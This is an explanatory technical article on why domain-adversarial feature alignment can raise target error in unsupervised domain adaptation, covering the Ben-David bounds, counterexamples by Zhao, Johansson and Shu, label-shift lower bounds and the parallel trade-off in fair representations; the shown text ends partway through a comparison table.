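# When aligning source and target features raises target error: lower bounds for domain-invariant representations

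## What is a domain-invariant representation, and why was it expected to help?

A domain-invariant representation is a set of features, computed from raw data by a trained function, whose distribution is the same in two collections of data. Machine-learning researchers use such features for unsupervised domain adaptation, where they have labelled examples from one setting, the source domain, and want a classifier that works in another, the target domain, from which they have only unlabelled examples. They hope that a classifier trained on features that look alike in both domains will be about as accurate in the target domain as in the source. Most of the recent methods reviewed in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) took this approach. But *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proved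 that when the two domains contain the classes in different proportions and the feature distributions match exactly, the sum of the errors on the two domains cannot fall below a certain positive value.

People use domain adaptation mainly because labeling data takes so much work. Wilson and Cook mention a dataset of street scenes that took people about an hour and a half per image to annotate, while synthetic street scenes are easy to generate.

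### The setting

For example, a classifier might have to tell cats from dogs. The source domain is product photos from a pet-supply shop, which show animals modeling beds and collars, and the labels come from the product listings. The target domain is photos that people take at home. Developers can collect thousands of these, but they are unlabeled.

The system has a trained encoder $g$, which turns a photo $X$ into features $Z = g(X)$, say a list of 256 numbers, and a trained classifier $h$, which turns the features into a prediction. Photos from both domains go through the same $g$ and $h$. The source error $\varepsilon_S(h \circ g)$ is the probability of a wrong prediction on a random product photo, and the target error $\varepsilon_T(h \circ g)$ is the same probability for a random home photo. Their sum is the joint error. Developers care about the target error, but they can estimate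 and reduce by training only the source error.

Source-only training ignores the home photos. If the shop shoots cats on white cushions and dogs on grass, a network trained this way may come to rely on the background and lose accuracy on photos taken in people's kitchens. An aligned representation would leave out cues like the background, so that the features of all product photos, taken together, would have the same distribution as the features of all home photos. This condition doesn't require home photos of cats to have the same features as the shop's photos of cats.

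Whether a domain-invariant representation helps depends largely on how the domains differ. Under covariate shift, the inputs have different distributions, but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. For example, home photos may be darker and more cluttered than product photos, but a given photo of a cat would be labelled "cat" in either domain. Under label shift, the label proportions differ, but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Cats might appear in 50% of the product photos and 80% of the home photos, but be posed and lit in the same ways in both. Under conditional shift, the inputs within a class have different distributions, as when cats sit up facing the camera in the product photos but lie asleep on sofas in the home photos.

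These cases overlap. The sleeping cats are an example of both covariate shift and conditional shift, since a sleeping cat is a cat in either domain. But label shift violates the covariate shift assumption wherever the classes are hard to tell apart. For example, if a certain kind of blurred photo is equally common among cats and dogs, such a photo shows a cat with probability 0.5 in the source and 0.8 in the target.

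### A bound on target error

The theory behind invariant features goes back to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. Its best-known form is a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Fix a class $H$ of classifiers, for instance all networks of one architecture. Then for every $h$ in $H$

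$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) \;+\; \lambda .$$

(The version for finite data adds a sampling term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.)

Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree on some fraction of product photos and some fraction of home photos. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs in $H$. A trained classifier may agree with a good one on nearly every product photo but disagree with it on home photos, and half the divergence caps how much the disagreement rate can rise. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so we can estimate the divergence without labelling the home photos.

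The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T$ that any single classifier in $H$ can reach. If it is large, no classifier in $H$ does well on both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues wrote that there is then no hope of finding a good target classifier by training on the source alone. Estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists a nonestimable term of this kind as a regular part of such bounds.

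For example, if the source error is 0.04, half the divergence is 0.30, and the best joint error is 0.05, the theorem bounds the target error by 0.39, which is a weak guarantee for binary classification. The divergence term accounts for about three quarters of that bound.

### From the bound to a recipe

Training can reduce two of the three terms, so the obvious approach is to minimize both. The 2006 paper suggested a model that explicitly minimizes the difference between the domains while fitting the source labels. It also suggested estimating that difference, for a given class of classifiers, by labeling every source example 0 and every target example 1, training a classifier to tell them apart, and calculating the divergence from its error. In the common approximation, an error rate of $e$ gives a divergence of $2(1-2e)$, so an error rate of 10% gives 1.6 and a chance-level error rate of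 50% gives 0. By this measure, an encoder has removed the divergence if the domain classifier does no better than chance on its features.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) built this into the training of a single network. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) extended that work under the name domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which comes from a 2014 workshop report by Ajakan and colleagues. Alongside the encoder and classifier, the method trains a discriminator $d$, a small network that predicts the domain from the features. A training step on the pet photos goes like this.

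1. Draw a batch of 128 photos, half of them product photos with labels and half home photos without, and pass them all through the encoder.
2. Let the classifier predict cat or dog for the product photos. Compute its loss $L_{\text{label}}$, and update the classifier and the encoder to lower it, as in ordinary training.
3. Let the discriminator predict shop or home for all 128 photos. Compute its loss $L_{\text{domain}}$, and update the discriminator to lower that.
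4. Send the gradient of $L_{\text{domain}}$ back into the encoder with its sign reversed, so that the encoder changes in the direction that makes the discriminator worse.

The reversal happens in a layer between encoder and discriminator that passes features forward unchanged and multiplies gradients by a negative number on the way back. With learning rate $\mu$ and encoder parameters $\theta_g$, the encoder's update is

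$$\theta_g \leftarrow \theta_g - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta_g} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial \theta_g}\right).$$

The penalty strength $\alpha$ sets how heavily training weights alignment against source accuracy. At $\alpha = 0$ the procedure is source-only training. Ganin and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 towards 1 on a fixed schedule because the discriminator's signal is noisy early in training. The schedule reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point. After training, developers discard the discriminator and use $h(g(x))$ on home photos.

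A discriminator that performs no better than chance is good evidence of alignment only if it is strong enough. Ganin and Lempitsky assumed a discriminator class rich enough to express the disagreement between any two classifiers in $H$. Under that assumption, the best discriminator's performance gives an upper limit on the divergence in the bound.

An ideal discriminator, which can use any rule and receives equal numbers of source and target features, measures two standard distances between their distributions. One is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and the ideal discriminator's accuracy is one half plus half this distance. For example, if cats make up 50% of one two-class dataset and 80% of another, the total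 variation distance between their label distributions is 0.3.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is the average number of bits an example carries about which distribution it came from, when a fair coin toss decides which one to draw from. It is 0 if the distributions coincide, 1 if they never overlap, and about 0.07 if one is 50% cats and the other is 80% cats. The ideal discriminator's average log loss, in bits, is 1 minus the divergence.

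Adversarial training is one instance of a more general objective. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) writes this objective as source error plus $\alpha$ times a distance between the source and target feature distributions. Some methods use the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's average over the source features and its average over the target features, among all functions in a chosen smooth family. Others use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the source features must be moved to match the target distribution. The difficulties with alignment do not depend much on which distance is used, because all of them are zero when the two feature distributions are the same.

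### Why it looked sound

Early results were good. Ganin and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested on the same kind of digits blended into patches of colour photographs. Source-only training classified 52% of the target digits correctly, DANN 77%, and training with target labels 96%. On a 31-category set of office objects, with Amazon pictures as the source and webcam pictures as the target, DANN raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. These were large gains for a method that used no target labels. However, the digit test favoured DANN because the target images were made from the source digits, so the ten classes should occur in about the same proportions in both domains.

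Two findings in the same paper fitted less well. Going from MNIST to photographed house numbers, DANN did not improve on the unadapted network's accuracy of about 25%. On product reviews, Ganin and colleagues reproduced an earlier observation about features from a denoising network, which is trained to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies. These features helped on the target even though they made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw data did. They remarked that this seemed to contradict the theory. There is no strict contradiction, since an upper bound may be loose, but the result was an early hint that target error and divergence need not rise and fall together.

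Ben-David and colleagues called a small $\lambda$ the most relevant case for domain adaptation. This was reasonable, since a person can sort both kinds of pet photo and some classifier presumably can too. Ganin and Lempitsky wrote $\lambda$ as a constant that does not depend on $h$. *UDALM* (2021), a paper on adapting language models, describes the term as relatively small and in practice ignored, and *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) still calls it a constant independent of $h$.

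If $\lambda$ does not change, alignment can lower the upper bound on target error. In the invented example, suppose alignment reduces the half-divergence term from 0.30 to 0.02 but raises source error slightly, from 0.04 to 0.05. The bound then falls from 0.39 to 0.12.

### The term that depends on the encoder

It is true that $\lambda$ does not depend on $h$. It is a minimum over the whole class, so swapping one classifier for another cannot change it. But it is a minimum over classifiers that all receive the same fixed input, and in domain-adversarial training the classifier's input is $g(X)$, where $g$ changes at every step. The best joint error that applies to the trained system is

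$$\lambda_g = \min_{h}\,\big[\varepsilon_S(h\circ g) + \varepsilon_T(h \circ g)\big],$$

with the minimum over classifiers that see only the features. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) accordingly writes both the divergence and the best joint error as functions of the representation.

The classifiers that work through a given encoder are only some of the possible classifiers on photos. Johansson and colleagues showed that restricting the choice to them may lower the divergence but cannot raise it, and may raise the best joint error but cannot lower it.

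A second argument for alignment has the same oversight. Ganin and Lempitsky reasoned that under covariate shift, matching the feature distributions would make target accuracy equal source accuracy. This requires covariate shift to hold for the features, but Johansson and colleagues pointed out that it can hold for the inputs and not for the features. Suppose the encoder gives the same features to every animal lying on a cushion. If those animals are mostly cats in the shop's photos and mostly dogs at home, the label probabilities given the features differ between the domains, even though no photo's label has changed.

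Some later work acknowledges the problem. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) warns against ignoring $\lambda$ and notes that algorithms like DANN implicitly change it. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a measurement in which the best joint error was much higher on DANN features than on features from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained without alignment. Zhao and colleagues construct a simple case in which perfect alignment raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

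If $\lambda_g$ rises to 0.60 in the invented example while the encoder learns to align the features, the limit on target error becomes 0.67, which is higher than before adaptation. The actual target error must also be high. No classifier on these features has a joint error below 0.60, so one with a source error of 0.05 must have a target error of at least 0.55. Both training losses would look excellent throughout, because neither uses target labels.

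## Can features be perfectly aligned while every target prediction is wrong?

They can, even if the classifier gets every source example right. Zhao and colleagues begin with the simplest aligned encoder, which doesn't yet show this. It ignores its input and gives every photo the same features, $g(x)=c$. The two feature distributions are then identical, but the classifier gives every photo the same answer. If half the photos in each domain show cats, it is wrong about half the product photos and half the home photos.

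This encoder aligns the domains perfectly but is useless. It is not a convincing counterexample, because domain-adversarial training also minimizes the source error, and a source error of 0.5 would be easy to notice. Zhao and colleagues accept that objection, so they look for an encoder that aligns the domains, allows a source error of zero, and still fails on the target.

### Two intervals

In their example an input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform on $(-1,0)$ and target inputs are uniform on $(1,2)$. From left to right, the label changes from 0 to 1 halfway through the source interval, at $-1/2$, and from 1 back to 0 halfway through the target interval, at $3/2$. One rule is right everywhere: predict 1 for inputs between $-1/2$ and $3/2$, and 0 for all others. The best joint error on the raw inputs is therefore 0, as long as the class of classifiers includes intervals like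 this one. (A single threshold isn't enough. The best one has a joint error of 1/2.)

The encoder shifts source inputs to the right by 1 and target inputs to the left by 1:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}x+1, & x\le 0\\ x-1, & x>0.\end{cases}$$

Both domains now have features that are uniform on $(0,1)$, so even an ideal discriminator can only guess which domain a feature came from. But a feature value $z$ could have come from the source input $z-1$ or the target input $z+1$, and these two inputs have opposite labels. The source label is 1 when $z$ is above 1/2, while the target label is 1 when $z$ is below 1/2.

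Now take any classifier $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each feature value. At each $z$ (apart from the single point 1/2, which has probability zero) one domain's label is 0 and the other's is 1, so $h(z)$ is right in one domain and wrong in the other. If $f'_S$ and $f'_T$ are the labels as functions of $z$, then

$$\varepsilon_S(h\circ g)+\varepsilon_T(h\circ g)=\int_0^1 \Big(|h(z)-f'_S(z)|+|h(z)-f'_T(z)|\Big)\,dz=\int_0^1 1\,dz=1 .$$

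This holds for every $h$, so the best joint error has gone from 0 to 1. A classifier that predicts 1 above 1/2 has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. If we move its threshold to 0.6, the source error rises to 0.1 and the target error falls to 0.9. So any improvement that developers measure on the source raises the target error by the same amount.

Alignment lowers one term in the bound on target error and raises another by the same amount. On the raw inputs, half the divergence is 1, its maximum, because two interval rules can agree on all of the source and disagree on all of the target. The best joint error is 0. On the features, half the divergence is 0 and the best joint error is 1. Since the source error is 0, the bound equals 1 in both cases and guarantees nothing. But after alignment, the source error and the divergence, which developers can measure without target labels,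 are both 0.

This failure comes from cross-label matching, in which the alignment places target examples of one class on top of source examples of another. Unequal label proportions play no part, because half the labels are 1 in each domain. Zhao and colleagues point out that their general lower bound, which depends on a difference in label proportions, is only 0 here.

A different encoder would have worked. It shifts source inputs as before but maps each target input $x$ to $2-x$, which flips the target interval as well as moving it. The features are again uniform on $(0,1)$ in both domains, but now the label is 1 for features above 1/2 in both. The table shows where the two encoders send four inputs.

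| Input | Domain | Label | Feature after shifting | Feature after flipping the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | source | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.2 | source | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.1 | target | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.8 | target | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both encoders align the domains exactly and allow a source error of zero, so the training objective gives them the same score. Neither is obviously simpler, since the graph of each is made of three straight lines. The target error is 0 with one encoder and 1 with the other.

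### Two coordinates

Johansson and colleagues give an example with an even plainer choice between a good and a bad encoder. Each input is a point in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Source inputs are spread evenly over the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and target inputs over the other two. In both domains, the label is 1 when the second coordinate is positive. The encoder keeps only one coordinate.

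For the pet photos, suppose the first coordinate measures the background, from white cushion (negative) to grass (positive), and the second measures how much the animal looks like a cat. The shop photographs its cats on cushions and its dogs on grass. In the photos taken at home, the cats are on grass and the dogs are on cushions.

| Photo | Quadrant | Domain | Prediction from the animal | Prediction from the background |
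|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on cushion | upper left | source | cat | cat |
| Dog on grass | lower right | source | dog | dog |
| Cat on grass | upper right | target | cat | dog |
| Dog on cushion | lower left | target | dog | cat |

Each coordinate, taken alone, is uniform between −1 and 1 in both domains, so both encoders are perfectly aligned. Each also allows a perfect fit to the source. With the second coordinate, the rule is to predict 1 when the value is positive, and it is right on every target input. With the first coordinate, the rule that fits the source predicts 1 when the value is negative, and it is wrong on every target input. (The formulas printed in the paper mix up the two coordinates, but the conclusion is correct.)

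Here too, each class makes up half the inputs in each domain. An encoder that keeps the background maps home photos of dogs to the same features as the shop's photos of cats, which is cross-label matching. Every classifier on these features has a joint error of 1, for the same reason as in the interval example.

In the four-quadrant example, one allowed encoder, which keeps the second coordinate, aligns the domains perfectly and supports a classifier that is right everywhere. Johansson and colleagues note that domain-invariant learning can't be relied on unless such an encoder exists, which is by no means certain in practice. Their example shows that even when one does exist, domain-invariant learning can still fail.

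### How far a flexible encoder can go

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, gave a general construction that does not depend on the geometry of these examples. It requires that no input can occur in both domains and that the encoder can compute any function. Suppose the best possible source classifier predicts "cat" for half the product photos. We can then choose any half of the home photos and have the encoder output a vector of ones for those photos and for the product photos classified as cats, and a vector of zeros for everything else. The features are perfectly aligned, and a classifier that predicts "cat" for the vector of ones has the lowest possible source error.

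In this construction, we can pick any half of the home photos. If half of them show cats and the other half show dogs, we could pick the dogs, and the classifier would get every home photo wrong.

When one class is much more common than the other, equal label proportions across the domains limit the target error. Suppose 90% of the photos in each domain show cats and the source error is zero. The classifier then predicts "cat" for 90% of the product photos and, because the features are aligned, for 90% of the home photos. At worst, it calls every home photo of a dog a cat and mistakes an equal number of cats for dogs, for a target error of 0.2. With ten equally common classes, every target prediction can be wrong, because an encoder can align each source class with the next class in the target.

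Shu and colleagues showed that requiring alignment doesn't rule out most bad networks if the encoder is unlimited. They constructed two perfectly aligned networks that agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so the divergence over the set of all aligned networks is 2, the maximum. This is consistent with the divergence of zero in the interval example, which compares classifiers on top of one fixed encoder. Training also chooses the encoder, so it can still produce an aligned network that is wrong on the target.

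The construction assumes unlimited encoders and exact optimization, so it may not describe what happens in ordinary networks. Shu and colleagues inferred from the practical success of domain-adversarial training that finite convolutional networks and gradient-based training provide constraints that the proof leaves out. This is plausible because the same filters process both kinds of photo, so a cat on a sofa probably produces features closer to those of a cat on a cushion than to those of a dog. If so, the architecture matches cats with cats, and the alignment penalty does nothing to ensure it. Shu and colleagues left a theory of the realistic case as an open problem.

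### Could another method have done better?

In the quadrant example, no method could be sure of doing better using the data alone. Either the animal or the background could determine the label. The labelled product photos and unlabelled home photos would be the same in both cases, but the correct labels for the home photos would be opposite, so whatever a method predicts, its target errors in the two cases add up to 1. A person would choose the animal, but only because they already know what "cat" means. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives a general form of this argument, in which two target problems can agree on everything observed in the source and disagree wherever the target labels are unconstrained.

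Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, had already turned this kind of argument into theorems that cover every learning method. They studied three assumptions that might make unsupervised domain adaptation feasible: similar inputs in the two domains (a small divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$), a small best joint error, and covariate shift.

The upper bound on target error implies that training on source data alone works when the source and target inputs are similar and the best joint error is small, even without covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift can't replace either condition, so combining it with only one of them is not enough.

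The proof for similar inputs plus covariate shift uses a row of evenly spaced points, for example 2,000 of them. The source is uniform over the 1,000 odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target is uniform over the 1,000 even-numbered points. The classifiers are thresholds, so two of them disagree on some stretch of the row. The numbers of odd and even points in any stretch differ by at most one, so its probability in the two domains differs by at most 0.001. By this measure the domains are almost identical. Covariate shift holds automatically because no point belongs to both domains.

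Now let the target labels be all 0 in one case and all 1 in another. The learner's data has the same distribution in both cases, and any classifier's target errors in the two cases add up to 1. So for any learning method, at least one of the two labellings gives a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. More data doesn't help, because the learner still can't tell which labelling is the true one.

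For the other combination, a small best joint error plus covariate shift, Ben-David and colleagues built a case with two possible worlds, where a different classifier does well on both source and target in each. In a version with round numbers, the source is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere. The target lies entirely between 0.95 and 1, where source and target points again alternate. If the target labels are all 1, the rule "always predict 1" has a source error of 0.10 and a target error of 0. If they are all 0, the rule "predict 0 above 0.85" has a source error of 0.05 and a target error of 0. The best joint error is at most 0.10 either way, but a learner can't tell from the data which rule to use.

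Other methods can also fail in this case. Source-only training picks the threshold at 0.85, which has the lower source error, so it predicts 0 for the whole target. Reweighting the source examples to resemble the target puts the weight on source points above 0.95, which have label 1, so it predicts 1 for the whole target. Each method gets every target label right in one world and wrong in the other. Ben-David and colleagues emphasized that reweighting can turn a good result into a terrible one.

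The theorems also clarify the effect of alignment in the interval example. The raw inputs satisfied covariate shift and had a perfect shared classifier, but the domains were far apart. The encoder's shift made the domains identical but left no good shared classifier, so it met one of the two conditions that matter and broke the other. The encoder that flips the target meets both, but the unlabelled data don't contain the information needed to choose it.

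### The cost in data

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that learning can require enormous samples even when the source and target domains share inputs. They assumed covariate shift and that every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. They also gave the learner a very small class of rules that is certain to contain a perfect one for the target.

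For example, suppose the source is uniform over $N$ inputs, half with label 0 and half with label 1. The target is uniform over one of these halves, and the learner knows that all target labels are the same. A single labelled target example would reveal the label of every target input. Without one, and with no other structure to use, the learner has to find an input that appears in both its labelled source sample and its unlabelled target sample. As in the birthday problem, this typically takes on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ examples.

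Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the result as a limit on the total number of source and target examples. If the learner must reach a target error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\epsilon+\delta<1/2$, no method succeeds in all such cases with fewer than

$$\sqrt{\big(1-2(\epsilon+\delta)\big)\,N}$$

examples. Take images of 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white. There are $2^{256}$ of them, so with $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$ the limit is about $2.6\times10^{38}$ examples.

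Nobody needs that many images in practice, because similar images tend to have the same label, and the theorem does not assume this. Ben-David gives a guarantee for labelling each target input like its nearest source example, assuming that few inputs lie near the boundaries between classes and that the source covers the target well enough. Ben-David and Urner also found settings where most of the large sample can be unlabelled target examples, which are usually cheaper. So unlabelled target data can help, provided some other assumption connects inputs to labels.

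### What the encoder is to blame for

Alignment can be partly to blame for the target error. In the quadrant example, no method could know which coordinate to trust, but the interval example better shows how an encoder can lose information that a classifier needs. A perfect rule existed for the raw inputs, but the encoder's shift mapped pairs of inputs that need different labels to the same feature, so no shared classifier on the features can express that rule.

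Source-only training might not have found the rule either. Suppose developers fit an interval classifier to the raw source inputs. Any interval from $-1/2$ to some endpoint $b\ge 0$ has zero source error, so the source data give no reason to choose $b=3/2$. If $b$ is 1 or less, the classifier predicts 0 for the whole target and has a target error of 0.5. If $b$ is between 1 and 2, the error is $|b-3/2|$, and if $b$ is above 2, it is 0.5 again. Alignment therefore did worse here than source-only training with intervals, because the shifted features with a perfect source fit give a target error of 1, while the intervals give at most 0.5. However, a more flexible classifier trained on the source alone could also have been wrong about every target input.

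*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on learning from several training environments, gives an example with a sharper contrast, in which source-only training generalizes to the target but adversarial alignment does worse than random guessing.

Target labels would help only if developers can still change the encoder or use separate classifiers for the two domains. In the quadrant example, a single labelled home photo is enough to choose between the animal and the background. But if developers keep the background encoder, or the shift in the interval example, and use one classifier for both domains, the joint error stays at 1 even if they label all the target data.

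## How much error does alignment force when class proportions differ?

Suppose cats appear in 50% of the shop's product photos but 75% of the photos people take at home. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) uses these proportions to show that aligning the features can make an accurate target classifier impossible.

A classifier on aligned features predicts "cat" equally often in both domains. If it gets every product photo right, it predicts "cat" for half of them, and therefore for half of the home photos too. But 75 out of every 100 home photos show cats, so it must label at least 25 of those cats "dog", and target accuracy is at most 75%.

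It can also be much lower. The table shows the best and worst outcomes for 100 home photos when the classifier labels exactly 50 of them as cats.

| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Cats called cats | 50 | 25 |
| Cats called dogs | 25 | 50 |
| Dogs called dogs | 25 | 0 |
| Dogs called cats | 0 | 25 |
| Target error | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The general result is Proposition 3.1 in the same paper. Let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the proportions of cats in the source and target, and measure alignment with any distance that is zero only when the two feature distributions are equal. If the source error and this distance are both zero, then

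$$\varepsilon_T \;\ge\; |p_S-p_T| .$$

Wu and colleagues argue that when cats make up a larger share of the target than of the source, an encoder that aligns the features has to map the extra cats to the same features as source dogs. A better encoder could have avoided this cross-label matching in the interval example, but no aligned encoder can avoid it when the class proportions differ.

### A bound for imperfect alignment

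In practice, neither the source error nor the distance between the feature distributions reaches zero. A more general bound allows for this, and its proof has three steps. Let $q_S$ and $q_T$ be the proportions of source and target photos, respectively, that the classifier labels as cats.

1. By the triangle inequality, the gap between the true proportions is at most the sum of three smaller gaps: $|p_S-p_T| \le |p_S-q_S| + |q_S-q_T| + |q_T-p_T|$.
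2. Predictions cannot differ between the domains more than features do. Whether the classifier predicts "cat" depends only on the features, so the total variation distance between them limits the gap: $|q_S-q_T| \le d_{TV}(Z_S,Z_T)$.
3. The predicted and true proportions in a domain differ by at most the error rate there. Cats called dogs lower the predicted proportion of cats and dogs called cats raise it, so the net change is no larger than the total number of mistakes. This gives $|p_S-q_S|\le\varepsilon_S$ and $|p_T-q_T|\le\varepsilon_T$.

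Putting these together,

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T \;\ge\; |p_S-p_T| - d_{TV}(Z_S,Z_T).$$

With two classes, $|p_S-p_T|$ is also the total variation distance between the label distributions. In the pet example this distance is 0.25, so perfectly aligned features have a joint error of at least 0.25. If the source and target feature distributions are 0.10 apart in total variation, the joint error is at least 0.15.

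The inequality also implies that a joint error of zero requires a feature distance of at least 0.25. At that distance, an ideal discriminator identifies the domain correctly 62.5% of the time. If developers train the features until an ideal discriminator is correct only 50% of the time, no classifier using those features can have zero error in both domains.

This bound is the best possible given only the label proportions and the total variation distance between features. Suppose the encoder outputs a single bit, and the classifier reads 1 as "cat" and 0 as "dog". The bit is right for every product photo and every home photo of a dog, but wrong for 15% of home photos, all of which show cats. The bit is then 1 for 50% of product photos and 60% of home photos, so the feature distance is 0.10. The joint error is 0.15, which is the minimum the bound allows.

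The bound applies to the sum of the two errors, so the mistakes could in principle all fall on the source. A classifier that predicts "cat" for 75% of the photos in both domains might get every home photo right and make all its mistakes on product photos. But developers have labels only for the source, so training reduces the source error and the forced mistakes fall on the target instead.

### The same conflict in fairness research

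Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this linear bound for two groups of people instead of two domains. Some fair classification methods train an encoder against a discriminator that predicts a person's group, as domain-adversarial training does with domains. The aim is demographic parity, where the classifier gives the positive prediction to the same fraction of each group. If the fraction whose true label is positive differs between the groups, any classifier that satisfies demographic parity has error rates on the two groups that add up to at least that difference, so at least one group's error rate is at least half of it.

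Zhao and Gordon use an extreme case to show that the bound is tight. Everyone in one group has a positive label, and everyone in the other has a negative label. A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies demographic parity. It is right about one group and wrong about the other, so the joint error is 1, which equals the difference between the groups' fractions of positive labels.

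Another experiment tested the trade-off on records from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. This was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women, a difference of 0.197. The network was trained with no adversary and then with increasingly heavy adversarial penalties. The middle column below shows 0.197 minus the measured gap in positive predictions, which is a lower bound on the joint error.

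| Adversary's weight | Gap in positive predictions | Lower bound on joint error | Measured joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.007 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 |

As Zhao and Gordon say, these results are consistent with their theory, but they aren't strong evidence for it. The joint error was already 0.275 without the adversary, and even exact parity requires only 0.197, so the theorem did not force any increase. Raising the adversary's weight to 5 removed most of the gap and added just 0.020 to the joint error, while going from 5 to 50 hardly changed the gap but added another 0.065. Most of the extra error must therefore have some other cause, perhaps that such a heavy penalty outweighed the signal from the labels.

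One response is to align the features separately within each class, so that high earners have the same feature distribution in both groups, and so do low earners. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, propose this and write that the lower bound then vanishes. This is only true if the features also separate the classes completely. When each class is aligned, the two overall feature distributions differ only because they mix the classes in different proportions. If $t$ is the total variation distance between the features of one class and those of the other, the linear bound becomes

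$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T \;\ge\; |p_S-p_T|\,(1-t).$$

With $t=1$ the bound is zero. With $t=0.8$ it is 0.05 in the pet example, and an encoder that gives every photo the same features has $t=0$, so the full 0.25 remains. (That encoder does align each class.)

### The Jensen-Shannon bound

Zhao and colleagues' lower bound for domain adaptation uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of total variation. The divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so their proof uses its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which does. The rest of the proof is much like that of the linear bound.

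Start with a lemma comparing predictions with features. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much information the features carry about the domain. The classifier computes its prediction from the features alone, so the prediction cannot carry more of this information than the features do. If $\hat Y$ is the prediction, then

$$d_{JS}(\hat Y_S,\hat Y_T)\le d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T).$$

Another lemma bounds the Jensen-Shannon distance between predicted and true labels within one domain. Lin proved that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is never larger than the total variation distance, which here is at most the error rate $\varepsilon$, as in step 3 above. So the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$, and the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is its square root, is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

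The triangle inequality, applied to true source labels, source predictions, target predictions and true target labels, now gives

$$d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)\;\le\; d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)+\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_T}.$$

To get a statement about the joint error, Zhao and colleagues use the fact that $\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$ is at most $\sqrt{2(\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T)}$. Rearranging and squaring yields their Theorem 4.3:

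$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2 .$$

The theorem requires the labels to be at least as far apart as the features. Otherwise the difference in the brackets would be negative, and squaring it would produce a positive lower bound that the proof does not support.

In the pet example, cats make up 50% of one domain and 75% of the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between these label distributions is 0.049 bits, and its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0.221. With perfectly aligned features, the joint error must be at least half the divergence, or about 0.024. The linear bound is 0.25, about ten times as high.

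Part of the difference comes from the last step of the proof, which is exact only when the two errors are equal. If the source error is zero, the step before it gives a target error of at least 0.049 instead of 0.024. Most of the difference comes from Lin's inequality, since 0.049 is still only about a fifth of 0.25.

### Which bound is stronger?

Zhao and Gordon compare the two bounds when the features are perfectly aligned, and the linear bound is then always at least twice as large as the squared bound. The linear bound equals the total variation distance between the label distributions, while the squared bound equals half their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is no larger than the total variation distance. They also prove a bound of the same squared form with the Hellinger distance, another standard measure of difference between distributions, and it too is weaker than the linear bound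 under perfect alignment.

With imperfect alignment, the answer depends on the distributions. The linear bound is also larger in the pet example if the encoder outputs one bit, which is 1 for half the product photos and for a somewhat larger proportion of the home photos:

| Home photos with bit 1 | Ideal discriminator's accuracy | Linear bound | Jensen-Shannon bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.024 |
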